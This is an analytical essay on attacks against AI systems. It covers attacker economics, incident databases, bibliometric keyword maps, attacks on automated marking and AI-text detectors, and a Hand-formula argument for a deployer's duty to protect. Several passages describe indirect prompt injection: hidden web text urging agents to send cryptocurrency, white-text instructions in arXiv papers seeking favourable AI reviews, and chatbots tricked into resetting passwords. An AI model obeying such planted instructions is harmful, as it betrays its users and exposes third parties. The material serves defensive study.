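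Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. As an invented example, suppose a simple cropped phishing page costs $10 and one in five gets past the detector, so each success costs $50. A gradient attack might need $10,000 of a specialist's time, after which nine in ten pages get through and each success costs about $11. The gradient attack becomes cheaper overall only after about 260 successes, and only if the detector's owner doesn't retrain it first. A small operation would therefore keep cropping, though a very large one might hire the specialist.

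Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

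However, successful gradient attacks could be absent from this evidence, because the phishing pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain. An attack that made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless wouldn't appear in that sample, and it wouldn't appear in the AI Incident Database either if nobody noticed it. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

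Later papers mostly repeat the point without new data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same team for the claim that there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders usually can't query such detectors, let alone see their parameters.

Gradient attacks can still be useful for testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. This search is similar to a gradient attack but less well directed, so given enough time, the attacker might find the same weakness that a defender finds using gradients.

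### How agents change the incentives

Effort is less of a barrier to attacks on language models, because a hidden instruction is very easy to write and can reach many agents at once. Attackers also have more to gain than before. A Menlo survey cited by TechRadar found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

Criminals have taken an interest in indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. This is better evidence of intent than another researcher's demonstration, but finding such a website doesn't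 prove that any agent sent money. The Instagram thefts remain a clearer case of harm, even though they may not have involved prompt injection.

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues still found relatively few documented attacks on systems in use. They wrote that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain attacks to sophisticated attacks on a particular model. The studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use, so they are weak evidence about attackers' choices now.

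Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about cost probably still holds, but it no longer suggests that AI systems are safe from attack. The Instagram thieves and the supposed security tester both used the easiest method, asking the AI system for what they wanted. A company that wants to prevent similar losses would gain more from limiting what its assistant can do than from making an image classifier resist tiny changes to images.

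### What incident databases count

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents and flaws. The table shows seven of them, with the number of entries each had in July 2026, taken from an updated version of the paper.

| Collection | Entries | Where entries come from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | Media, research papers | All kinds of AI harm, including attacks |
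| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Users' submissions | Security flaws |
| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Users' submissions | AI security flaws |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Over 1,500 | Media, research papers | Ethical and security problems, criminal use of AI |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Media, research papers | Ethical and security problems, criminal use of AI |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Anonymous reports | Ethical and security problems |
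| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Media, research papers | Ethical and security problems, criminal use of AI |

The largest collection has more than 500 times as many entries as the smallest because the collections cover different things. A biased hiring program can count as an AI incident even if nobody attacked it, while a flaw listed on Huntr may never have harmed anyone. Bieringer and colleagues therefore record flaws and incidents separately. Under their definition, an AI security incident must both affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and lead to harm. A flaw can cause more than one incident, and several flaws can be involved in the same incident.

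ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques, with case studies, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Kumar and colleagues had asked for something like it in 2020, when they proposed that researchers register new attacks alongside those by criminals and governments. Defenders can use ATLAS to learn what an attacker might try, but it is much less suitable for counting attacks because the case studies include researchers' tests.

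*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examined supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS. Some were attacks that academics carried out on real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to do the same. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Yet *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) combined scenarios from ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and the research literature into a set of 89 "real-world" attacks, which a reader could easily take for 89 crimes.

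Databases also miss many attacks. Most rely on news reports, so they over-represent famous victims and attacks that outsiders can see. A stolen White House account makes headlines, but when a fraudster learns which payments a bank's model lets through, both the fraudster and the bank have reason to keep quiet. Some victims never find out, because membership inference can look like a few ordinary queries and a backdoor may stay unused for years. Bieringer and colleagues expect affected companies to report more attacks as laws begin to require it.

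Agents make incidents harder to reconstruct. An attack may begin with a document the agent reads in March and end with a payment in June. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording what the agent read, which tools it used, what it stored in memory and which tasks it passed to other agents. But such records may contain passwords and private messages, so a reporting system that collected them would become a target.

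For these reasons, nobody can give a reliable rate of attacks on AI systems. A rate needs a count of successful attacks and a count of the systems exposed to them over the same period, and neither exists. It is also unclear how to count incidents, since the Instagram thefts could be one incident or 20,225. A rising number of entries could mean more attacks, wider use of AI, more journalists covering the subject, or all three. Sorting the reports automatically wouldn't solve this, and Bieringer and colleagues found ChatGPT of limited use for labeling incidents.

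## Why do bibliometric studies link adversarial machine learning with education and generative AI?

Counts of publications need as much care as counts of incidents. Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publication records, such as authors, citations and keywords. Researchers often use these records to draw keyword maps, in which a line joins two terms that appear in the same papers. A map that places adversarial machine learning beside education and generative AI does not necessarily mean that many people study attacks on the AI used in schools. All three terms may be common in papers about ChatGPT, or a database may have given some papers the wrong keywords.

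The link is also less well documented than readers might assume from the question. Several published maps join two of the three terms, but none of those described here lists all three in one cluster.

### How researchers make a keyword map

For *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) collected papers on AI governance from the Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They searched for uses of AI that the Act bans or treats as high-risk, including education, and kept 510 papers after checking titles and abstracts. These papers had 1,478 different keywords. The team counted each pair's co-occurrence, the number of papers containing both keywords, and dropped pairs that occurred only once, which left 75 keywords and 132 links. The strongest links, including the one between "ChatGPT" and "education", came from only five papers each.

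In full counting, a paper adds one to the count for every pair of its keywords, so a paper with 5 keywords adds to 10 pairs and a paper with 20 adds to 190. Papers with long keyword lists therefore influence the map most. Fractional counting reduces this effect by giving each pair in a paper with n keywords a weight of 1/(n − 1).

Researchers also set a threshold, the minimum number of papers in which a keyword must appear to be mapped. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, mapped 608 papers with full counting and a threshold of five. *Generative AI in Education* (2025) covers 3,808 papers and maps only the 65 keywords that appear at least 65 times. A keyword found in 64 of those papers would be left out, so a subject can be missing from a map even if researchers study it.

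Two common terms will share some papers by chance, and normalisation corrects for this. For keywords A and B in a collection of N papers, a widely used measure is:

strength = (papers with both × N) / (papers with A × papers with B)

Suppose a collection has 2,000 papers, with "adversarial machine learning" in 120 and "generative AI" in 400. If the terms were unrelated, they would appear together in about 120 × 400 / 2,000 = 24 papers. If they appear together in 60, the strength is 60/24 = 2.5, meaning they co-occur 2.5 times as often as expected by chance.

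Suppose the database had wrongly given the tag "adversarial machine learning" to 40 of the papers on generative AI. Without those errors, the tag appears on 80 papers, 20 of which are also tagged "generative AI", while chance would produce 16. The strength falls to 1.25. The errors made up a third of the tags but caused five-sixths of the apparent excess over chance.

Normalisation can also exaggerate links between rare terms. In the same collection, two keywords with five papers each would have a strength of 160 if they shared two papers. When counts are small, a difference of a few papers can change the ratio considerably. In Kim and colleagues' data, "ChatGPT" is a keyword in 23 papers and "education" in 26, so chance would give about 1.2 shared papers. The actual number is five, about 4.3 times as many, but three shared papers would give a ratio of only 2.6.

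Normalisation matters for adversarial machine learning because the field is large. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts 8,984 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in China. It puts China's share at 27%, which implies about 33,000 articles in total. The United States had 6,064 and India 3,848. Over the period, output grew by 395% in India and 105% in China but fell by 9% in the United States. American articles were cited more on average (43 times, compared with 26 for China and 12 for India), so the number of articles is a poor guide to influence.

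The last step is clustering. A program divides the keywords into groups so that links within each group are stronger than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues used a measure called modularity:

Q = (1/2m) · Σ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between keywords i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of all links to keyword i, and m is the total weight of all links in the map. The sum covers only pairs in the same group, and the program searches for the grouping with the highest Q. Each keyword goes into exactly one group, even if it has strong links to several. Two keywords that never appear in the same paper can still be grouped together if both have strong links to a third.

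### Which terms do the published maps join?

Azmi and colleagues found "adversarial machine learning" in 40 of the 608 AI safety papers they studied, or 6.6%. They also name generative AI as a new topic but don't mention education among the keywords.

Korobkova, Masalimova and colleagues (2025), in *Bibliometric insights into artificial intelligence's ethical and social dynamics*, mapped 234 papers on AI ethics. They name ChatGPT and generative AI as recent additions, but not adversarial machine learning or education. Their description of the map is unreliable in places. For example, they report high "Cohen's kappa coefficients" for some keywords, but this statistic measures how far two people agree when they classify the same items and has no obvious place in a keyword map.

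The choice of database also affects which terms appear together. Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, ran the same search for AI ethics in two databases and used 9,860 papers from Scopus and 10,500 from the Web of Science. "Higher education" was a central theme in Scopus, alongside ChatGPT and generative AI, but "education" was less central in the Web of Science. The keywords formed two clusters in Scopus and four in the Web of Science.

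The table also includes *Text Mining Approaches for Exploring Research Trends in the Security Applications* (2025), a study of generative AI and security, and the maps that Radanliev and colleagues made for their review of attacks on AI. The table shows which terms appear among each study's main keywords or topics.

| Study | Collection | Adversarial machine learning | Education | Generative AI or ChatGPT |
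|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azmi and colleagues | 608 papers on AI safety | Named | – | Named |
| Korobkova and colleagues | 234 papers on AI ethics | – | – | Named |
| Tararina and colleagues | About 10,000 papers on AI ethics from each of two databases | – | Named | Named |
| Kim and colleagues | 510 papers on AI governance | – | Named | Named |
| *Generative AI in Education* | 3,808 papers on education | – | Named | Named |
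| *Text Mining Approaches for Exploring Research Trends in the Security Applications* | 1,047 papers on generative AI and security | Only as a search term ("adversarial attack") | Named | Named |
| Radanliev and colleagues | 973 and 101 papers on attacks on AI | Named | – | – |

Education and generative AI often appear together, which is unsurprising since students and teachers use chatbots. But some of these results partly reflect the methods used. Kim and colleagues searched for "education", so it was bound to be prominent. They also removed technical terms such as "machine learn" and "neural network" before their analysis, which made a technical field less likely to appear.

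### Do the fields share a subject?

The best evidence for this link comes from *Text Mining Approaches for Exploring Research Trends in the Security Applications*. It reports that a topic called "AI and Security in Education" made up 40% of its 1,047 papers, compared with 5% for healthcare security.

The researchers found this topic with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The program finds the sets of words, but people have to name them. This topic's name refers to security, but none of the words reported for it do. They are "ChatGPT", "education", "student" and "technology".

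The paper chosen to represent the topic, by Torres and colleagues, covers academic integrity, privacy and the reliability of information. It proposes safeguards including encryption of student data, access controls and security training. These would protect school records from many kinds of theft, but they have little to do with making a model resist adversarial examples or poisoned data. The bibliometric study places weaknesses in language models under a separate topic. It therefore shows that education is prominent in a broad literature on AI, security and privacy, but not that many researchers study attacks on educational AI.

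Radanliev and colleagues instead mapped papers about attacks. In the smaller collection, "adversarial machine learning" appears with "deep learning" and "cybersecurity". In the larger one, the main themes are deep learning, classification and adversarial training. Education isn't among the main terms they report for either collection, though it should be prominent in at least one map if attacks on educational systems were a major subject.

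### Does generative AI act as a hub?

Two subjects can seem related because each has a link to a third. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 papers are about generative AI, including all 200 with the keyword "education" and all 100 with the keyword "adversarial machine learning". Even if the two keywords have no special connection, they will appear together in about 200 × 100 / 800 = 25 papers. Across the whole collection, we would expect only 200 × 100 / 2,000 = 10 by chance, so the strength is 25 / 10 = 2.5. This is the same figure as in the earlier example, even though every paper here is tagged correctly. A researcher can detect the effect by repeating the calculation within the 800 papers, where the strength falls to 1.

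"ChatGPT" was one of the search terms in the text-mining study of generative AI and security, so it was almost guaranteed a central position in the keyword network. It has the highest degree centrality, which is the share of other keywords it links to directly. The published value of 0.939 fits a network of 50 keywords in which "ChatGPT" links to 46 of the other 49. It also has the highest betweenness centrality, which measures how often a keyword lies on the shortest path between two others.

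Tararina and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that ChatGPT is the hub. In their Web of Science map, ChatGPT had a betweenness of zero, while "artificial intelligence" had 105.7. In Scopus, the figures were 0.5 and 52.8. The general term "artificial intelligence" was therefore the main connection between subjects in that literature, though it was also a search term.

Echchoayeby, Abbaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Without Infrastructure*, measured a hub effect in 1,371 papers on AI and personalised learning by comparing how densely three groups of keywords were connected. Density was 0.20 between ethics and applied AI, 0.21 between technical terms and applied AI, and only 0.11 between ethics and technical terms. To estimate the uncertainty, they recalculated the densities 1,000 times with random samples of the links, and the 95% ranges for the direct and indirect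 connections didn't overlap. Ethics and technical work therefore connected mainly through applications. Generative AI wasn't the hub in this study, but the result shows that two subjects can look close on a map even when they connect mostly through a third.

The most likely reason for a cluster containing all three terms is that generative AI is a hub connecting the other two, since this requires neither a large shared subject nor mistakes in the data. This explanation is weaker within a collection where every paper is about generative AI, because the shared subject can't explain why education and adversarial machine learning appear together more often than chance would predict.

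### Could the index keywords be wrong?

Scopus records have two kinds of keywords, according to *How do Author keywords and Indexed keywords work?* (2024), a help page from the database's owner, Elsevier. Authors choose author keywords to describe their papers, while Scopus chooses index keywords from standard vocabularies that Elsevier owns or licenses. Standard terms help readers find papers that use different names for the same subject, but a mistake in assigning them can affect many papers at once.

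Researchers don't always separate author keywords from index keywords. Azmi and colleagues' table of "author keywords" includes "Article" in 26 papers and "Human" in 32. Few authors would choose "Article" to describe a paper's subject, so these are probably index keywords. The table also has separate rows for "Reinforcement Learning" and "Reinforcement Learnings". If index keywords are mixed in, the 40 papers on adversarial machine learning may include some whose authors never used the term.

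This kind of mixing can lead to false conclusions. Tararina and colleagues found that "human" and "article" connected many subjects in Scopus, and concluded that its papers focus more on interaction between humans and AI. A simpler explanation is that the database routinely adds such words to medical papers. The same cluster contains "female", "male" and "aged", which typically describe the people in a medical study.

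*Generative AI in Education* may contain a similar mistake. It lists "contrastive learning", with 203 occurrences, and "federated learning", with 118, among the signs that its papers focus on education. Both are machine-learning techniques. Contrastive learning, for example, trains a model to represent related items similarly and unrelated items differently. The word "learning" may have led to an error when the database assigned the keywords, when the researchers interpreted them, or at both stages.

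Some of the 203 papers could also really be about contrastive learning. The search covered papers that mentioned generative AI and any word beginning with "learn", so a technical paper on language models and machine learning would match even if it had nothing to do with schools. The collection includes 1,259 papers in computer science. But if all 203 were in that field, they would make up 16% of its papers, which seems high for such a specialised technique in a collection about education. Wrong index keywords are therefore plausible, but only a check of the individual papers could confirm them.

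"Adversarial machine learning" isn't among the keywords that *Generative AI in Education* reports, and none of the other studies tests whether a database has assigned the term wrongly. Another vocabulary, IET's *Inspec Thesaurus* (2025), lists subject terms for a database run by the Institution of Engineering and Technology. In January 2025 it made "adversarial machine learning" a full index term, having previously used "computer crime" and "learning (artificial intelligence)" instead. The same update added "generative AI", "large language models", "primary education" and "secondary education". A sudden rise in papers with these tags could therefore come from the new vocabulary rather than new research.

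Inspec also lists "adversarial neural nets" as related to both "adversarial machine learning" and "generative AI". Its entry for "adversarial neural nets" includes generative adversarial networks, which have little in common with attacks on AI beyond the word "adversarial". Someone assigning keywords could easily confuse these terms. But the entries for primary and secondary education don't list any of them as related, and there is no evidence that Scopus takes its keywords from Inspec. Wrong indexing therefore remains a hypothesis for why adversarial machine learning appears in these studies.

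### Attacks on automated marking and peer review

Education has some connection with attacks on AI, even though the keyword evidence is weak. Marking software is a natural target because students want better marks and can choose what the software reads. In 2020, The Verge reported that a 12-year-old American boy worked out that his school's marking software looked for certain words. He wrote two full sentences followed by a list of words related to the question, and got full marks. This is an evasion attack, and it works much like adding office words to a spam message.

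Language models introduce another weakness. If a teacher asks one to mark an essay, the student can hide an instruction in white text, as the caterer did in the message to Dana's mail assistant. A model that only suggests a mark can't leak files, but a wrong mark can still harm other students if they compete for places or scholarships. The school could have the software read an image of the page, so that white text disappears, but a student could still write an instruction in visible words.

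Attempts at prompt injection have already appeared in peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding instructions to AI systems, hidden in white or tiny text, in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share unpublished work. The instructions told the systems to give favourable reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. This is indirect prompt injection because the instructions reach the model through a paper that a reviewer gives it. The hidden text shows that someone tried to influence reviews, but not that any model obeyed or that any paper was accepted because of it.

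One researcher defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. But an author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could ask the model to include a harmless, unusual phrase in the review. An instruction to praise the paper benefits the author if nobody notices it. The organisers of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, compared such instructions to offering a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it.

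### AI-text detectors and false accusations

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A student who rewords a chatbot's answer to get past the detector is carrying out an evasion attack. Tararina and colleagues cite research on university writing centres, where student tutors had to deal with requests to reword, or "humanize", machine-written text.

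Detectors can also flag work that students wrote themselves. Many treat predictable wording as a sign of a language model, but people with a limited vocabulary also write predictably. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the error rate fell to about 12%. The sample was small and the detectors are now old, so these rates may not apply to current products.

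A low error rate can still lead to many false accusations, because students may have written most of the essays themselves. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In OpenAI's own tests, it correctly flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written. At those rates, the detector would correctly flag 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the other 900, so about 76% of the flagged students would be innocent. If half of the 26 students it caught learned to evade it, it would correctly flag only 13, and about 86% of the flagged students would be innocent. Evasion therefore lets more cheating through and makes each accusation less reliable.

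A teacher shouldn't treat a detector's result as proof, and lowering the threshold to catch more evasion would usually cause more false accusations. *Generative AI in Education* describes alternatives some institutions are trying, such as asking students to disclose their use of AI and assessing work as it develops. These depend less on a classifier that students have reason to attack, though disclosure relies on honesty and continuous assessment takes more of a teacher's time.

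### Teaching AI security

Education and adversarial machine learning also overlap when people learn how attacks work. Developers who find the subject futuristic, as one security analyst did in the 2020 interviews, are unlikely to consider attackers when they design a product.

Students can practise on systems built for the purpose. With the linear spam filter, they could find the words with the largest weights, get a message past the filter, retrain it on the altered messages and try again. This would teach them why a defence that stops an earlier attack may fail against an adaptive one. For language models, the security company Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password, with stronger defences at each level. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tested chatbots from several companies in supervised sessions.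 The high attendance shows interest in such exercises, but it does not show that participants later build safer systems.

Teachers and other ordinary users need less technical knowledge, but they should know that a document can contain instructions they can't see and that a detector can be wrong. *Generative AI in Education* lists "AI literacy", "prompt engineering" and "academic integrity" among its keywords, but none for attacks on AI. Education researchers may use other terms for attacks, so the keywords alone aren't enough to tell whether AI literacy courses cover them.

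Teaching people to attack AI could also help some of them do harm. But many successful attacks on real systems, such as asking Meta's assistant to change an email address, were so simple that the attackers needed no training. A course can also limit the risk by using practice systems and teaching each attack together with its defence.

### What can a keyword link show?

A keyword link can show that two terms appear together in a collection of papers more often than chance would predict, but not why they do or whether the papers are about the same problem. It also doesn't measure how often attacks happen, since many papers might describe the same attack and researchers might not study a common one.

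Someone who finds adversarial machine learning beside education on a map can check the link by redrawing the map with author keywords only, which removes mistakes in index keywords. They can also recalculate the link within papers on generative AI, to test whether that topic is a hub connecting the other two, or repeat the search in another database. Another check is to read the abstracts of the papers that carry both keywords, which would take an afternoon for the 60 papers in the worked example.

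Keyword maps can also miss real connections. A paper about hidden instructions to reviewers might use the keywords "prompt injection" and "peer review", and a paper about false accusations might use "AI detection" and "academic integrity". Neither would add to the link between "adversarial machine learning" and "education", although both are about attacks on AI in education or research.

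## Is there an ethical duty to protect AI systems against attack?

A student whom an AI-text detector wrongly accuses didn't choose the detector, and the people who lost their Instagram accounts didn't choose to let a chatbot reset passwords. The ethical argument for safeguards starts with people in this position:

1. Deploying an AI system exposes people to attacks that the deployer can foresee.
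2. Many of these people haven't consented to the risk and can't protect themselves.
3. The deployer can reduce the risk at a reasonable cost.
4. Therefore, the deployer ought to reduce the risk or not deploy the system.

The argument also relies on an unstated moral premise, that it is wrong to impose a risk on people without their consent when you could reduce it at a reasonable cost.

### From not harming to not endangering

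Most moral theories include a duty not to harm others, which medical ethics calls non-maleficence. That duty isn't enough to establish a duty to protect AI systems, because the attacker does the harm and the deployer only makes it possible. The duty to protect them has to rest on a duty not to endanger people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing one down without checking whether anyone is below. The second act is less wicked, but few people would excuse it, even if the brick hit no one.

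A duty never to put others at risk would be absurd. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises its residents' chance of dying, and if every resident had a veto, nobody could drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it in some cases, such as a fair exchange of risks. Drivers, for example, accept some risk from one another so that they can all travel.

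AI systems often involve no such exchange. If Dana's mail assistant leaks the salary list, the leak harms colleagues who may never have used the assistant and who impose no similar risk on the company.

The premise that attacks are foreseeable is strongest for prompt injection. A company that lets an assistant read mail from strangers and open private files should expect someone to hide an instruction in a message. It can't call such an attack unforeseeable just because it didn't look for the risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers must test their systems extensively before deployment to avoid being negligent, and that someone who knows about a risk and still takes too little care is reckless. The premise is weaker for attacks known only from laboratories, such as calculated changes to an X-ray.

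### People who can't refuse or protect themselves

Face recognition is the clearest example of a system that people can't refuse. Albert, Penney and colleagues note in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that people subjected to it may have no way to opt out or to control it democratically. Clearview AI, which collects images of faces from the internet, asked people who wanted to opt out to send a picture of their government ID.

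Customers who do choose a product usually can't tell how secure it is. Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, explains the consequences with George Akerlof's model of used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A developer that spends heavily on resisting attacks has the same problem as the owners of good cars if customers can't see the difference. Public tests of AI models help, but they rarely cover the finished product with all its permissions.

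Anderson also argues that security fails when the party who could protect a system isn't the one who suffers from an attack. When American customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks there grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

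Experts see a similar mismatch in AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for acting. The survey covers AI risks in general, and opinions about responsibility can't by themselves establish a duty.

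### The Hand test

The third premise depends on what counts as a reasonable cost. A well-known test comes from an accident in New York harbour in January 1944, when a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a pier, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it fails to take precautions when:

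B < P × L

Hand decided that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

Suppose a company's mail assistant has a 2% chance each year of a leak that would cost people $5 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $40,000 a year would halve the probability and so reduce the expected loss by $50,000 a year. This is more than the safeguard costs, so the test requires it.

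The company should compare the safeguard's cost with the reduction in expected loss, as *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) does for partial precautions. At $60,000, the safeguard would cost less than the original expected loss of $100,000, but the test would not require it because it would reduce that loss by only $50,000.

The ethical duty can require more than self-interest does, because the company must also count other people's losses. If it would bear only $1 million of the $5 million loss itself, the safeguard would save it just $10,000 a year, and it wouldn't buy the safeguard if it considered only its own money.

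A company also cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors are equally careless. Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, argues that the formula's main achievement was to free reasonable care from custom. In an earlier case, Hand had written that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt new devices. In the 2020 interviews about machine-learning security, most organisations said they lacked the right tools, so common practice was a poor standard in that field too.

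### Where the test fails

The test needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable rate of attacks on AI systems. In a 1949 opinion that Keating quotes, Hand himself called attempts to put numbers on the test's factors "illusory" and said they could at best direct attention to the factor that mattered most.

A company can partly avoid the problem by asking how likely an attack would have to be for the safeguard to pay for itself. In the example, halving a probability p saves an expected p/2 × $5 million, which exceeds $40,000 if p is above 1.6%. A company confident that the true probability is higher doesn't need to know it exactly. But if plausible estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, the company still can't tell whether the safeguard would pay for itself.

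Uncertainty also lets a company choose convenient numbers. *agent-risk* (2026), which describes a method for assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could pick a definition of loss or a safety margin that favours approval. It recommends declaring the method and decision rule before seeing the results, and reporting a range where the evidence doesn't settle the outcome. Even an honest estimate can quickly go out of date, because attackers adapt to the target's value and defences.

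Engineers can handle dangers whose probability they don't know. One way is inherent safety, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a factory that replaces flammable materials instead of installing fire extinguishers. Taking away a mail assistant's ability to send mail similarly removes a hazard, however likely an attack is.

Some losses have no obvious price. Hand wrote in 1940 that deciding how much care is due involves a choice between "incommensurables", things with no common measure. Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, suggests valuing such a loss by what reasonable people would spend to reduce its risk. If they would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is $10 million. This gives the formula a number, but the number would be lower for poorer people because they can afford to spend less on safety,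 even though their lives aren't worth less.

Adding up everyone's costs and losses can also hide who bears them. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* discusses the Ford Pinto, whose design could lead to deadly explosions. Ford argued that adding an $11 safety feature to each car would cost $137 million in total and prevent only $49.5 million in losses. The jury still found the company negligent. The article proposes first comparing the person with the greatest burden and the person with the greatest expected loss. In the Pinto case, that means comparing a buyer who would have paid $11 more with one who risked burning to death.

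A company can pass the test and still leave people with a serious risk. In the worked example, the safeguard leaves an expected loss of $50,000 a year, which falls mostly on other people. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that the formula therefore allows too much risky activity, even when applied perfectly. Suppose the protected assistant produces only $30,000 of benefit a year, counting everyone who gains from it, and no further safeguard is worth its cost. The company isn't negligent under the formula, but it shouldn't run the assistant.

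Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, argues that courts and ordinary people don't judge negligence by comparing total risks and benefits. The Hand formula, which makes that comparison, is more convincing as a minimum standard. A company has no good excuse for rejecting a safeguard that clearly costs less than the harm it prevents, but even if it passes this test, it may still owe people more protection, compensation, or a decision not to deploy.

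### If no system can be fully secure

Some people object that a duty to protect AI systems asks for the impossible. Anderson shows how large an attacker's advantage can be. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, so there is only a 1% chance that these include the attacker's flaw. (Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and 10%, which don't follow from his own assumptions, but the attacker has the advantage either way.)

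However, the duty is to take reasonable care. Hand started from the fact that every vessel sometimes breaks from its moorings, and concluded that owners should prepare for it. The objection does show that nobody has a duty to buy a safeguard that doesn't work, which is a reason to test defences with adaptive attacks before relying on them.

If reasonable safeguards leave too much risk, the other option under this argument is not to deploy the system. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) asks whether people should entrust human lives to systems that a knowledgeable attacker could easily manipulate. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) found that ethical concerns are one reason companies abandon AI projects or never start them. A company can also limit what a system is able to do, for example by letting an assistant summarise mail but not send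 it.

### If the attacker is to blame

A thief who tricks an AI assistant into handing over an account is more to blame than the company that built the assistant. The *Carroll Towing* case doesn't settle whether the company is also at fault, because it concerned careless harbour workers. In an earlier case, a judge had cleared the owner of an unattended power boat that boys maliciously cast loose in Brooklyn, but Hand said that decision had no bearing on his.

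Hand's reasoning about foreseeability can still support the ethical argument. He thought the barge's owner should have expected hasty and careless work in a crowded wartime harbour. Attacks on a popular assistant that can reset passwords are at least as predictable. If a landlord refuses to put a lock on the front door of a block of flats and a burglar gets in, the tenants can reasonably blame the landlord as well as the burglar.

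Several parties can share responsibility for the same harm, even if one deserves more blame. Hand divided the damage from the sinking equally between the barge's owner and the two companies whose workers had failed to secure it properly. In an attack on an AI system, the attacker should usually bear more than an equal share, having intended the harm. But attackers are often anonymous or abroad, and blaming them doesn't protect the next victim.

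### What safeguards cost other people

Safeguards also have drawbacks for people other than the deployer. Hardening an image classifier usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. If a hospital's system reads 100,000 scans a year and a defence lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, the system will make 1,000 more mistakes a year. The defence is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 1,000 equally serious mistakes caused by attackers in that time. With no known attacks on patients' scans, the hospital would do better to control who can alter or submit images.

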